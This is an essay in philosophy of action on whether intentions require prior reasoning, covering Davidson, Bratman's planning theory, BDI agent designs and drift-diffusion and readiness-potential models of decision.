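Davidson's "Intending" (1978) opens with someone who intends to build a squirrel house. He hasn't deliberated or reasoned about it, or even decided to do it, and he may never start building. According to reading (a) this can't happen, yet it sounds perfectly possible. A defender who insists that the man reasoned and then forgot would need evidence for that besides her own theory. Davidson adds that people can come to have an intention so slowly that they can't say when it happened.

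Unreasoned intentions also occur in the middle of ordinary actions. When Davidson writes the "a" in "action", he already intends to write the "c" next. He could explain why, but he doesn't work it out letter by letter. Habit and skill provide more examples. Ally points out that skilled drivers and tennis players give little conscious attention to much of what they do, and nobody doubts that they are acting. Inattention by itself therefore can't show that someone isn't acting, and Ally counts even absent-minded chin-rubbing as action.

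Davidson still has to say what the man's intention to build a squirrel house is. He denies that it is a kind of promise, because the man would owe himself no apology if he changed his mind. He also denies that it is a belief about what the man will do, since reasons for intending differ from reasons for believing. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to reef the mainsail, but the squall doesn't in itself give him a reason to believe that he will. An intention isn't simply a want either, since people want many things they don't intend to do.

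Davidson's own proposal is that an intention is an "all-out judgement" that an action is desirable. A want corresponds only to a qualified judgement, such as Ana's judgement that the bus is better given her brother's illness. When she makes an all-out judgement, she drops the qualification and judges that taking the 14 after work is desirable. Davidson argues that she can judge this in advance, even though some ways of taking the 14, such as being on it when it crashes, would be terrible. She judges in the light of what she believes about the evening, and she doesn't believe that the bus will crash. He compares an intention to an interim report, which its author may revise after learning more.

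Davidson says that a person can come to have an all-out judgement without deciding, choosing or deliberating, although he introduces it as something that can conclude practical reasoning and describes it as a judgement in the light of all the agent's reasons. These claims are compatible if an intention has to be the kind of judgement that reasoning could lead to, but the agent need not have reached it by reasoning. Similarly, someone could infer from wet umbrellas that it is raining, but most people come to believe it by looking out of the window.

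Philosophers also disagree about the form. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads Davidson's account as anti-reductionist, with intention as an irreducible state of the subject, which would separate the account from the desire-belief view. *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010) rejects the idea that an intention in action must contain a verdict about what is desirable, and holds that such an intention is properly expressed as "I am doing such-and-such". Neither view provides the prior episode of reasoning that a defender of (a) needs.

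### The regress

The squirrel house makes (a) look false, and the regress argument is meant to show that (a) couldn't be true of everything people do. Gilbert Ryle gave a famous version of the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. On this view, a chef must recite his recipes to himself before he can cook. But people can also consider rules stupidly, as the chef would if he called to mind the recipe for the wrong dish. To consider his recipes intelligently, he would first have to consider how to consider them, and so on without end, so he could never start cooking.

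Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012) give a version about acting for reasons. Applied to Ana, it runs:

1. Suppose that people can act for a reason only if they first deliberate about what to do.
2. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. Ana thinks about buses because she wants to get to the hospital.
3. So before Ana thinks about buses, she must deliberate about whether to think about them.
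4. She does that for a reason too, so she must deliberate before that as well, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, so nobody could ever act for a reason.
6. People do act for reasons, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary, and that deliberation itself depends on these processes. They consider deliberation a valuable tool that people need only some of the time. McAninch notes that critics raise a similar objection to the guidance condition, which seems to require an endless series of acts of recognition. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* considers the reply that people can respond to something as a reason without representing it as one. It describes this reply as promising but notes that it requires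 a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what reasons are in other terms.

The same argument works for intentions. If Ana deliberates intentionally, she needs an intention to deliberate, which by (a) must come from earlier deliberation. A defender could reject step 2 and say that Ana's deliberation just starts, because the question of how to get there occurs to her. That stops the regress at something that happens in Ana, and the point of (a) was that such happenings can't make an intention hers. Alternatively, the defender could exempt mental acts and require reasoning only before outward ones such as catching buses. The regress argument allows this, since it shows only that people do some things for reasons without deliberating first. But if Ana can turn her mind to the timetable for a reason without deliberating first, it is hard to see why she couldn't get up from her desk in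 the same way.

Another regress threatens the reasoning itself. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still declines to accept Z, so Achilles asks him to accept (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. The usual moral is that a reasoner must at some point move from premises to conclusion without a further premise to license the move. Ana, too, could accept that her brother's illness and the 14's route give her good reason to take the bus, and still not settle on taking it.

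Boghossian's taking condition risks adding another premise like C. He once thought such problems could not be solved, but he now answers two versions of them. First, if a thinker had to infer that her premises support her conclusion, that inference would need a taking state of its own. He replies that in basic cases she has an intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion follows. Second, if she needed another inference to apply what she takes to be so, the regress would start again. He answers with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls his strokes without his inferring anything during the rally.

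The tennis example is plausible, but it doesn't support (a). It suggests that people can respond intelligently to a particular situation without reasoning about it, as the player does when the ball comes to his left. A defender of (a) would have to say that the player forms no new intention at that moment and only carries out one he already had.

Broome avoids Carroll's regress by treating the link between premises and conclusion as a disposition to derive the conclusion from the premises, so the link never becomes another premise. Others reject or reinterpret the taking condition. Wright (2012) thinks Boghossian's difficulties are a reason to drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. *Inference and the taking condition* keeps a form of taking but treats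 it as an aspect of believing the premises, not an extra belief.

### Tacit reasoning and unused abilities

Defenders of (a) can reply that much reasoning is tacit. Boghossian describes someone who learns the steps for starting up a phone and soon does them while thinking about other things. She still has the rules, because when the phone doesn't respond she tries to recall them and goes through them again. He thinks quick inferences are similar. A person who remembers that it rained last night concludes at once that the streets are wet, and she can properly put "so" in front of the conclusion. Ana may have reasoned this way on her second morning. She would drop her plan at once if she heard that the ward had closed to visitors, as one would expect if the plan rested on a tacit premise about visiting. But one would expect the same if her wish and belief had caused the intention directly,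 as on reading (b), so it is hard to tell from her behaviour which account is true.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that inference is at its core a transition guided by rules built into the mind's architecture, and that such transitions are enough for implicit taking. This stops the regress, because nobody needs a reason to run a built-in rule. It also undercuts the motive for (a), because if a built-in rule takes Ana from a wish to a plan, she seems to have no more part in forming the plan than she had on the desire-belief view.

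Mark Richard, whose proposal Boghossian discusses, connects responsibility with what people do after a thought occurs to them. In his example, his light won't go on, and he finds himself thinking that he probably pulled a wire loose while changing the bulb. He didn't observe the process that led to this thought, but it is up to him whether to keep it. Boghossian objects that this makes Richard responsible for the output of his reasoning and not for the reasoning, and that he would need explicit reasoning to check the output anyway. The first objection matters less for intentions, because Ana's brother wants to hold her to the output, her plan to visit. If she finds herself set on going and keeps the plan when she could drop it, she can answer for it however it arose.

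On a weaker form of the requirement, which Davidson suggests with his example of the cook and the sage, an agent needs only attitudes from which he *could* have reasoned to what he does. The regress doesn't affect this version, because the agent need not reason before every act. But he can meet this requirement even if his intention didn't come from those attitudes. Ana could have reasoned from her brother's illness to taking the 14 even in the case where the news gave her a headache and she took the 14 home because of the headache. To exclude that case, this version needs the causal condition in reading (b).

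### Reasoning with maps

The examples of reasoning so far have premises that one could write as sentences. *Thinking with maps* asks whether thought could also occur in maps, although many philosophers are convinced it must be language-like. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, argues that reasoning can use cognitive maps, which are mental representations of geometric structure. In the brain, these maps depend partly on place cells, which respond to particular locations, and on grid cells, each of which responds to many locations in a regular pattern.

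In Junker's example, Asha is at the café and Bengi is at the library. The park is west of the café, and the library is west of the park. Someone who has only these sentences needs several steps to work out that Bengi is west of Asha, but someone who puts everything on a map can read it off. Moving Asha's marker also changes her relations to everything else on the map, whereas someone with a list of sentences has to update each relation separately and may miss some.

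On Junker's account, planning a route can start from a question, such as how to get from A to B, which prompts a search of memory for a map of the area. The person constructs possible routes on the map and selects one, given constraints such as distance. If she also wants what the route leads to, and it has a higher expected value than the alternatives, she forms an intention to follow the route. Suppose Ana's bus to the hospital is cancelled. She pictures the town, sees that the hospital is just behind the railway station, and decides to take the train. She has reached a conclusion about what to do without stating a premise about the station.

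Junker counts this as reasoning because the conclusion responds to the contents of earlier states and the process responds to rational norms. As some evidence that the process responds to these norms, he cites Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who found that people's brains replayed possible future paths more before a decision when planning was more useful. He also thinks that map users can meet the taking condition through feelings of confidence or fluency, which experience calibrates. This is less convincing, because Boghossian's depressive might feel confident as he moves from thinking about fun to thinking about suffering. Junker stays neutral on whether reasoning requires taking.

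Maps are poor at representing conditionals, or facts such as that someone, somewhere, is drinking coffee. Ana's intention to take the train *unless her brother rings* probably needs something more like language. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that cognitive maps are non-conceptual, unlike beliefs and desires. A philosopher who thinks that reasoning must start from such attitudes could therefore refuse to count Junker's cases as reasoning, but that would exclude one of the most ordinary ways people work out what to do.

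Junker also notes that a map allows parallel processing, because it represents all the locations and relations at once. An intention could then come both from reasoning and from a parallel process. Ana could still state her steps on only one of the two mornings, but that would no longer show that she reasoned only on that morning.

### What remains of the requirement

Broome doesn't accept (a), though his theory of reasoning gives it much of its support. He finds it plausible that rationality forbids beliefs without any basis, but says that on the face of it "baseless intentions are fine". He also imagines an angel that never reasons and doesn't need to, because automatic processes keep its attitudes coherent. Boghossian argues that the angel isn't fully rational, because it can't see what its beliefs rest on. Broome replies that it could see this even if the processes are automatic. Both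 could allow that an agent who knows the basis of its attitudes is better placed than one who doesn't.

A requirement about what an agent can do with an intention is therefore easier to defend than one about how the intention began. For example, Ana might need to be able to find out the grounds for her plan, and to revise or drop it if they fail. The regress is not an objection to this requirement, and neither is the squirrel house, since the man could presumably say what he likes about squirrels. Explicit reasoning may also be necessary in practice for hard problems, such as planning a journey with four connections, because few people could solve them any other way.

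The claim that tacit reasoning precedes every intention is also still defensible, as long as tacit reasoning isn't a further act that needs its own reasons. But nobody has shown that the claim is true, and in that form it is hard to distinguish from reading (b). Not every intention needs an explicit episode of reasoning before it, so a neural network that never goes through stated steps could still have intentions. On the version about revision, though, the network would have to be able to detect when the grounds for a plan no longer hold and change the plan accordingly.

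## The view that an intention is defined by the role it plays in plans

Michael Bratman built his planning theory around what people do with intentions they already have, such as dropping a plan when its grounds fail. Earlier philosophers had mostly started with intentional action, explained it by a desire and a belief, and then tried to extend that explanation to intentions for the future. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started with intentions for the future, like Ana's during the afternoon, and asked what part they play in a person's further thinking. On his theory, a state is an intention because it plays that part.

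Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people don't leave every decision until the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, and Ana can compare buses more carefully at lunch than when the 14 is pulling away from the stop. People also need to coordinate with others and organise their own activities. Once Ana has settled on coming at six, her brother can expect her and she can put off her shopping until tomorrow.

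### What a plan does once someone has it

In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That settles whether he is going, so he stops considering whether to stay on. It also means he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, but a cab or a bus after the meeting would fit. He compares only these remaining options in the ordinary way, weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he picks a six o'clock cab, then at six he will at least try to get one.

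Bratman identifies two demands behind this pattern. The first, means-end coherence, requires people to fill in their plans in time to carry them out. On Friday he can leave the choice between cab and bus open, but if he still had no idea on Sunday evening, he would be failing to meet this demand. The second, consistency, applies to plans but not to desires. A person's plans must fit with each other and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if those beliefs were true.

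Finally, an intention has to be fairly stable. If Ana reconsidered the visit every ten minutes, deciding on it would save her no effort, and her brother couldn't rely on her. Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration part of the definition of an intention. Sinhababu instead attributes whatever stability intentions have to the desires that make them up.

### Two equally good bookshops

Suppose Ana wants to take her brother a book. Two shops near her office stock it at the same price, and she has time to visit only one. She has no preference, but she settles on the shop by the bank. She works out which exit to use, tells a colleague to meet her there, and stops thinking about the other shop. Her desires needn't have changed, and she may still think the two shops equally good, so being settled on an option isn't the same as wanting it more than the alternatives.

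In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes people as planning creatures who sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. These cases are awkward for Davidson's proposal that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. Suppose Ana finds two shops equally attractive. If an intention is a judgement that visiting a shop is *at least as good* as any alternative, she makes that judgement about both shops, and so intends to visit both despite believing that she can't. If it is a judgement that visiting a shop is *better* than any alternative, she makes it about neither, and so intends to visit neither, like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay.

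Sinhababu could say that a small fluctuation in Ana's desires breaks the tie. That would explain why she leaves the office, but a second fluctuation a minute later could favour the other shop, and people in her position don't usually turn round halfway.

*Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass*, a thesis on the puzzle, argues that Bratman doesn't solve it either, because adding plans to a theory of practical reasoning still doesn't explain why a person should choose *that* option. This seems right, but Bratman needs only the weaker claim that Ana can be settled on one shop without judging it better. The criticism does bear on how intentions begin, since Ana can reason her way to the tie but not from the tie to the shop by the bank. She may have thought of that shop first or tossed a coin, but however she settled on it, the state she ended up in does everything that an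 intention does.

### Plans inside plans

On the desire-belief view, an intention is the product of a short process that starts from desires and beliefs. Most of Ana's intentions that day don't arise like this. By lunchtime she is settled on visiting her brother. At three she asks herself how to get there, which she does only because she intends to go. She doesn't consider a four o'clock lift from a friend, because she has a meeting at four. She then chooses the 14 over a taxi, and later decides how to pay. At each stage she faces a question because of an earlier intention, and some of the answers are already ruled out before she weighs anything.

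Plans can work in layers like this because they are partial. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch. That plan clashes with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open, since she could use a credit card. If she had fixed every detail in advance, she would have had more to undo.

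Bratman calls intentions "framework reasons", because they determine which options a person weighs. He thinks their force comes from how well the whole practice of planning serves her rational desires. A defender of the desire-belief view might instead treat an earlier intention as one more desire, with its own weight. Bratman denies that intentions give people reasons in this basic way, and so avoids the odd result that Ana could make a pointless journey worthwhile just by deciding to go.

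The layers show that desires and beliefs often aren't the only inputs to an intention. Some intentions may still come in one step from a desire and a belief, as Ana's decision to visit may have. She is also still weighing desires and beliefs when she compares the bus with the taxi.

The planning theory also leaves largely open where the first intention in a series comes from. Bratman usually imagines people forming intentions by weighing reasons, but the roles he lists all concern what an intention does once it is formed. A plan that came to Ana out of habit, or while she was daydreaming, could raise the question of how to carry it out and exclude rival options just as well. Its origin matters more to whether she is reasonable to keep it. On Bratman's account, she is if it was reasonable to form the intention and has been reasonable since then not to reconsider it.

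### When to think again

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on once her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison makes intentions look too easy to abandon. He imagines choosing the theatre over a piano concert, then finding that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hearing on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either discovery might make him reconsider, but he wouldn't have to. He would have to reconsider if he learned that the theatre had burned down, because he can't rationally intend what he believes to be impossible.

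Even if he would switch to the quartet if he thought about it, it might be better not to think about it. Reconsidering takes time, and he may have arranged other things around the theatre, such as dinner with a friend. If the trouble of working out new arrangements would outweigh the slight improvement to his evening, he does better to go into the theatre as planned. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned on reflection.

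He can't find out which case he is in by deliberating about whether to deliberate, because that would use up the time he was trying to save. Bratman says people mostly rely on habits and on mechanisms that make certain problems stand out. He judges a particular failure to reconsider by the habit behind it, and the habit by how well it serves the person's rational desires in the long run. He limits this to cases where the person doesn't stop to deliberate, to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which means sticking to a generally useful rule when one can see that breaking it would be better. He conjectures that designers of artificial planners may not need this limit.

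So even in a theory built around planning, people usually keep or reopen their intentions without reasoning about whether to do so. Anyone who thinks commitment always requires explicit reasoning would have to reject this part of the theory.

### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned some of these ideas into logic. They wanted a specification for artificial agents that would also approximate a theory of human action. Their main notion is a persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition, on which an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

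1. She believes that *p* is not true now.
2. She has the goal that *p* be true later.
3. She will not give up this goal before she believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

In symbols, where □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing it by accident. If Ana boards the 14 thinking it is the 22, she hasn't carried out her intention to take the 14.

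The definition also separates what people intend from what they merely foresee. Ana may believe that visiting her brother means missing a television programme without having a persistent goal of missing it. If the broadcaster moved the programme to tomorrow, she wouldn't look for another way to miss it. Creel says the logic handles many such cases but not all.

Condition 3 is very strict. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent who meets it "fanatically committed". If the hospital discharged Ana's brother at four, Ana would still go to the hospital under this condition, because she could get there. Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker commitment, relative to a reason, which she could drop when the reason lapsed.

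Munindar Singh found a different fault, which Creel reports. Singh supposes that he has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal for ever, so Singh eventually gives it up. By condition 3, he must first believe either that Kohl is on top of Everest or that Kohl never will be. Suppose that Singh never comes to believe that Kohl never will be, and that he believes Kohl is on top only when it is true. Then Kohl must at some point be on top of Everest, even if Singh does nothing to bring this about and Kohl never hears of the goal.

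The proof goes wrong because persistence alone doesn't make anyone look for means. Singh fails to meet Bratman's demand for means-end coherence, since someone who intended to get Kohl up Everest would at least have to telephone him.

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, while Rao and Georgeff treat it as a separate basic notion. A person could therefore accept much of the role Bratman describes and still think that suitably arranged beliefs and desires fill it. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that this dispute hardly matters to someone building an agent, who has good reason to give intentions their own place in the design whatever they consist of.

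### An agent that filters its options

Bratman, Israel and Pollack sketched such a design. Their agent stores beliefs, desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving goals. One process proposes ways to complete its plans, and another proposes new options when its surroundings change. A filter then discards options that conflict with existing plans, for example because they would take up the same half-hour, and a deliberation process weighs the rest. The filter is useful only if it takes less computation than deliberation, so it may discard some compatible options and keep some conflicting ones. An override mechanism runs in parallel with the filter and can send a conflicting option to deliberation if it looks important enough.

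The paper illustrates the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a blank screen, planning to replace the picture tube. If she finds that someone has turned the contrast down, she should reconsider, because turning it up is far cheaper. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than it is worth. If she finds a slightly better spare tube on site, it may be best to ignore it and fit the one she brought. Her designers can't make her reconsider only when doing so is worthwhile, because an override that accurate would already have to work out whether the new option was better, and Rosie could then adopt that option without deliberating.

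Programmers have since built many belief-desire-intention agents, usually called BDI agents, around a repeating loop. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, in teaching slides of 2013, divide practical reasoning into deliberation, which yields intentions, and means-ends reasoning, which yields plans. A simple loop with both parts, and with the filter and override added, looks like this:

```
repeat:
    beliefs = revise(beliefs, what the sensors report)
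    drop intentions believed achieved or impossible
    options = find_means(intentions, beliefs)
              + find_opportunities(desires, beliefs)
    options = those that fit the intentions
              or trigger an override
    intentions = deliberate(options, intentions,
                            desires, beliefs)
    do the next step of the plan
```

Suppose a delivery robot runs this loop in an office building. It has standing desires to deliver parcels, keep the lobby tidy and keep its battery charged. A parcel arrives that has to be on the third floor by eleven.

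| Round | The robot detects | Effect on its options and intentions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A parcel and some litter | It has no plans yet, so both options pass the filter. It adopts the delivery. | Picks up the parcel |
| 2 | The litter, still there | Tidying would make the parcel late, so the filter discards it. The lift and the ramp both pass, and it adopts the lift. | Goes to the lift |
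| 3 | A broken lift | It drops the lift as impossible but keeps the delivery, and adopts the ramp. | Starts up the ramp |
| 4 | A nearly empty battery | Charging clashes with the delivery but triggers the override. It postpones the delivery. | Goes to the charger |

In round 2 the robot doesn't weigh the litter against the parcel again, and in round 3 it changes the means but keeps the end. The code specifies when `deliberate` runs and what it receives, but not how it works. Cariani notes that the 1988 design is neutral about this. A programmer could write `deliberate` as a chain of inferences, as a sum like the one for Ana's three desires, or as a neural network that weighs all the options at once.

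### Reopening an intention cheaply

Bratman, Israel and Pollack did not specify what should trigger the override. Researchers have tested possible triggers in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes for points while new holes keep appearing. Pollack and Ringuette had the agent reconsider when a new hole was worth more than its current target by a set number of points. Kinny and Georgeff had agents reconsider at fixed intervals. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did best when the grid changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast.

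Cariani's 2024 proposal is meant to work for any task. He first considers triggering the override whenever an alternative is much more desirable overall than the current plan. But working out overall desirability is most of what deliberation does, so the agent would save almost nothing. He suggests that it look only at "known determinants", meaning those factors behind its preferences that it can read off at little or no cost. It should reconsider if, for at least one such determinant *d*,

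*d*(alternative) − *d*(current plan) > threshold for *d*.

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points that is 6 steps away, and a hole worth 9 points appears 14 steps away. If its threshold for points is 3, the difference of 4 triggers deliberation, even though the new hole is further away. The agent may then decide to keep heading for the first hole. The rule compares options only if they are alternatives in the same decision, such as which hole to fill next.

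The proposal is a more precise version of Bratman's idea that people reconsider by habit, since an agent can follow the rule without reasoning about its plan. An obvious gap is that the agent would ignore an alternative that was slightly better in every respect but passed no threshold, however good it was overall. Cariani says that researchers still need to compare his rule with its rivals in simulations.

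### Putting learned parts inside planning agents

Engineers have also begun to replace parts of the BDI loop with neural networks and other systems that learn from data. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, surveyed 98 works, 50 of which used large language models. They sorted the works by which part of the agent the learned component handled:

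| Part of the agent | Works |
|---|---|
| Planning | 62 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Filtering intentions | 3 |
| Generating options | 0 |

Some works appear in more than one row. Of the 62 on planning, 51 used learning to generate new plans, and others used it to choose among plans or repair them. Engineers have thus mostly used networks to find means, and rarely to exclude options that clash with what the agent has already adopted. The three works on filtering mostly do it implicitly. In one, a language model breaks a goal into smaller goals, which the survey counts as filtering.

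Agiollo and Omicini suggest that engineers avoid these parts because learned systems are hard to verify and language models can produce irrelevant or impossible options. The counts don't show that networks can't do the filtering. They also depend on the surveyors' judgement, since many of the agents weren't designed as BDI agents and the surveyors had to decide which part of each system corresponded to which part of the loop. Experiments on language models themselves are needed to find out whether a model on its own holds to a goal in the way commitment requires.

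### Does the role itself require reasoning?

Bratman describes intentions as inputs to further practical reasoning. If that is part of what makes a state an intention, then a system that does no reasoning can't have one, however firmly it sticks to a single option. Intentions would still require reasoning, but after they form. A review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supports this objection. According to the review, Bratman treats the demands on plans as part of what plans are, and someone who disregards them is incompetent at reasoning about what to do. That charge doesn't apply to a thermostat, because it doesn't plan.

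A planning theorist can accept this about thermostats. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps returning the room to that temperature, but it never looks for another source of heat when the boiler breaks, and it has no other plans to keep consistent. The objection concerns what else the system must be able to do, so accepting it doesn't bring back the requirement that every intention come from reasoning. Ana could find herself set on visiting her brother without having thought it through, and then reason about which bus to take.

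It is also unclear how much reasoning the role requires. The filter in the 1988 design may only check whether two activities overlap in time, and Junker's map users can read a route off a mental map. Boghossian would probably not count either process as inference, because neither requires anyone to take one thing to support another. But Bratman's case for plans is that they save effort and help with coordination, and a process that reliably found means and ruled out clashes would do both, even if it had no steps that anyone could state. Anyone who wants the role to include reasoning in Boghossian's sense needs an argument that Bratman's theory doesn't supply.

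Another reply is that Bratman is describing only agents like us, who have limited time and a strong need to coordinate. A machine that could deliberate about everything in an instant might not need to filter its options, and an animal might settle on one prey without planning anything further. Calling these states intentions stretches the theory. If a state needn't guide any further planning, it is harder to say how it differs from the agent's strongest desire.

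The hardest part of the objection concerns norms. Bratman says in *Rational Planning Agency* that planning involves guidance by norms such as consistency. A system might produce consistent plans without such guidance, because its options never happen to clash. One could test for at least a thin kind of guidance by creating a clash on purpose. For example, an engineer could add a second appointment at six o'clock to the robot's plans and see whether the robot detects the conflict and moves one of them, or sets off for both.

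## How a parallel, probabilistic network can settle on one action

If the `deliberate` step of a planning agent is a neural network, the network has to turn a spread of scores into one option and then stay with that option for as long as the plan requires. A softmax rule followed by a random draw selects an option but does nothing to maintain it. Suppose a program gives Ana's bus a probability of 0.67 and draws again every hour from one o'clock to five. The chance that all five draws select the bus is 0.67⁵, or about one in seven, and a person whose plans changed that often would not be settled on anything. Neuroscientists and modellers have described mechanisms that do better, and none of them requires steps that anyone could state.

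### Weighing until a threshold

Suppose Ana is choosing between the bus and a telephone call. In an accumulator model, one quantity, *x*, tracks the balance between them. It starts at 0. Considerations that favour the bus push it up, considerations that favour telephoning push it down, and random fluctuations push it either way. She settles on the bus if *x* reaches an upper bound *z*, and on telephoning if it reaches −*z*. The best-known model of this kind, the drift-diffusion model, has the equation

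d*x* = *A* d*t* + *c* d*W*.

During each brief interval d*t*, the balance shifts by a steady amount, *A* d*t*, and a random amount, *c* d*W*. The drift *A* is positive if the considerations favour the bus on the whole, and *c* sets the size of the noise. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for how often the process ends at the right bound and how long it takes on average:

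probability of the favoured option = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*Az*/*c*²))

mean decision time = (*z*/*A*) × tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. With a drift of 0.5, noise of 1 and bounds at ±1, the first formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and the second gives 2 × 0.46 = 0.92, in the drift's unit of time.

| Drift | Bounds | Favoured option wins | Mean time |
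|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | ±1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0 | ±1 | 50% (neither favoured) | 1.00 |

Wider bounds make the process slower but more reliable, while stronger considerations make it both faster and more reliable. In the last row, nothing favours either option, yet the process still ends, after about the same time as in the first row.

The first formula is the softmax rule for two options whose scores differ by 2*Az*/*c*². A system can therefore choose with softmax probabilities without computing them or making a separate random draw, because the noise acts while the system weighs the options.

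Adding up noisy evidence is also a sound way to reach a conclusion. During the Second World War, statisticians developed a test that scores each observation by the logarithm of how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. An observation twice as likely under the first hypothesis adds 0.69 to the total, and one twice as likely under the second subtracts 0.69. The test stops when the total reaches a bound, and no other method achieves the same accuracy with fewer observations on average. Bogacz and colleagues' drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this test.

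Some neurons behave much like *x*. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, reviews recordings that Shadlen and Newsome, and later Roitman and Shadlen, made in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps control eye movements. The neurons' activity changes gradually, even when all the dots move at random, and the rate of change depends on how many dots move together. About 80 milliseconds before the eyes move, the activity no longer depends on how hard the display is, only on which way the monkey is about to look, as one would expect if the monkey commits when the activity reaches a fixed level.

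A monkey that looks left has both judged that the dots are moving left and acted on that judgment, so these recordings don't separate the judgment from the intention to look. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, separated judging from acting by adding a delay. Five participants watched moving dots, waited before reporting the direction, and then set a clock to the moment when they felt they had decided. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to the clock times alone and used it to predict how often each person would choose each direction. The predictions were good for four of the five participants.

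They also looked at trials where the model placed the decision near the middle of the display. On those trials, motion in the first half influenced the choice more than motion in the second. People seem to stop weighing evidence once they reach the bound, even though useful evidence is still arriving. Forming a plan, in Bratman's sense, ends weighing in a similar way, but these participants had decided only what to believe about the dots' motion.

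### When noise fixes the moment

People also make movements with no particular reason to make them at one moment rather than another. Benjamin Libet asked people to watch a fast clock, move whenever they felt like it, and then report where the clock hand was when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp record a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, which can begin a second or more before such movements. People report feeling the urge only about 150 to 200 milliseconds before they move. Many researchers concluded that the brain starts the movement before the person has decided to make it.

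Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explain the build-up differently. Their accumulator is leaky: its total drains away in proportion to its size. A weak, steady push raises the total to a little below the threshold, where it hovers until a run of noise happens to carry it across. Researchers measure the readiness potential by aligning recordings to the moment of movement and averaging them. Because every recording ends with a crossing, the average climbs smoothly even if nothing in the brain was preparing to move when the climb began.

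Schurger and colleagues set the model's three parameters (threshold, push and leak) to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential (*r*² = 0.96). They then tested a new prediction by interrupting people at unpredictable times with clicks that meant "move at once". If activity constantly fluctuates towards and away from the threshold, people should respond fastest when it is already close. The fastest third of responses followed a larger build-up than the slowest third, and this build-up began well before the click.

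In this model, a person's goal of moving at some point soon raises the baseline, and noise determines exactly when they move. Schurger and colleagues compare this to someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. She will take a sip sooner or later, but there may be no reason why she reaches for it now and not half a second later. Someone who holds that intentions come from desires and beliefs can explain why she put the cup there, but the exact timing of her reach doesn't follow from any of her attitudes, and it would be odd to require that it did.

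The model shows that noise could produce the readiness potential, but its developers say this doesn't prove that it does. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a tedious wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the decrease was greater when people chose the moment themselves. A leaky accumulator reproduced this result only when the noise was assumed to shrink before the skip. This suggests that a more orderly process than drifting noise probably precedes at least some of these actions.

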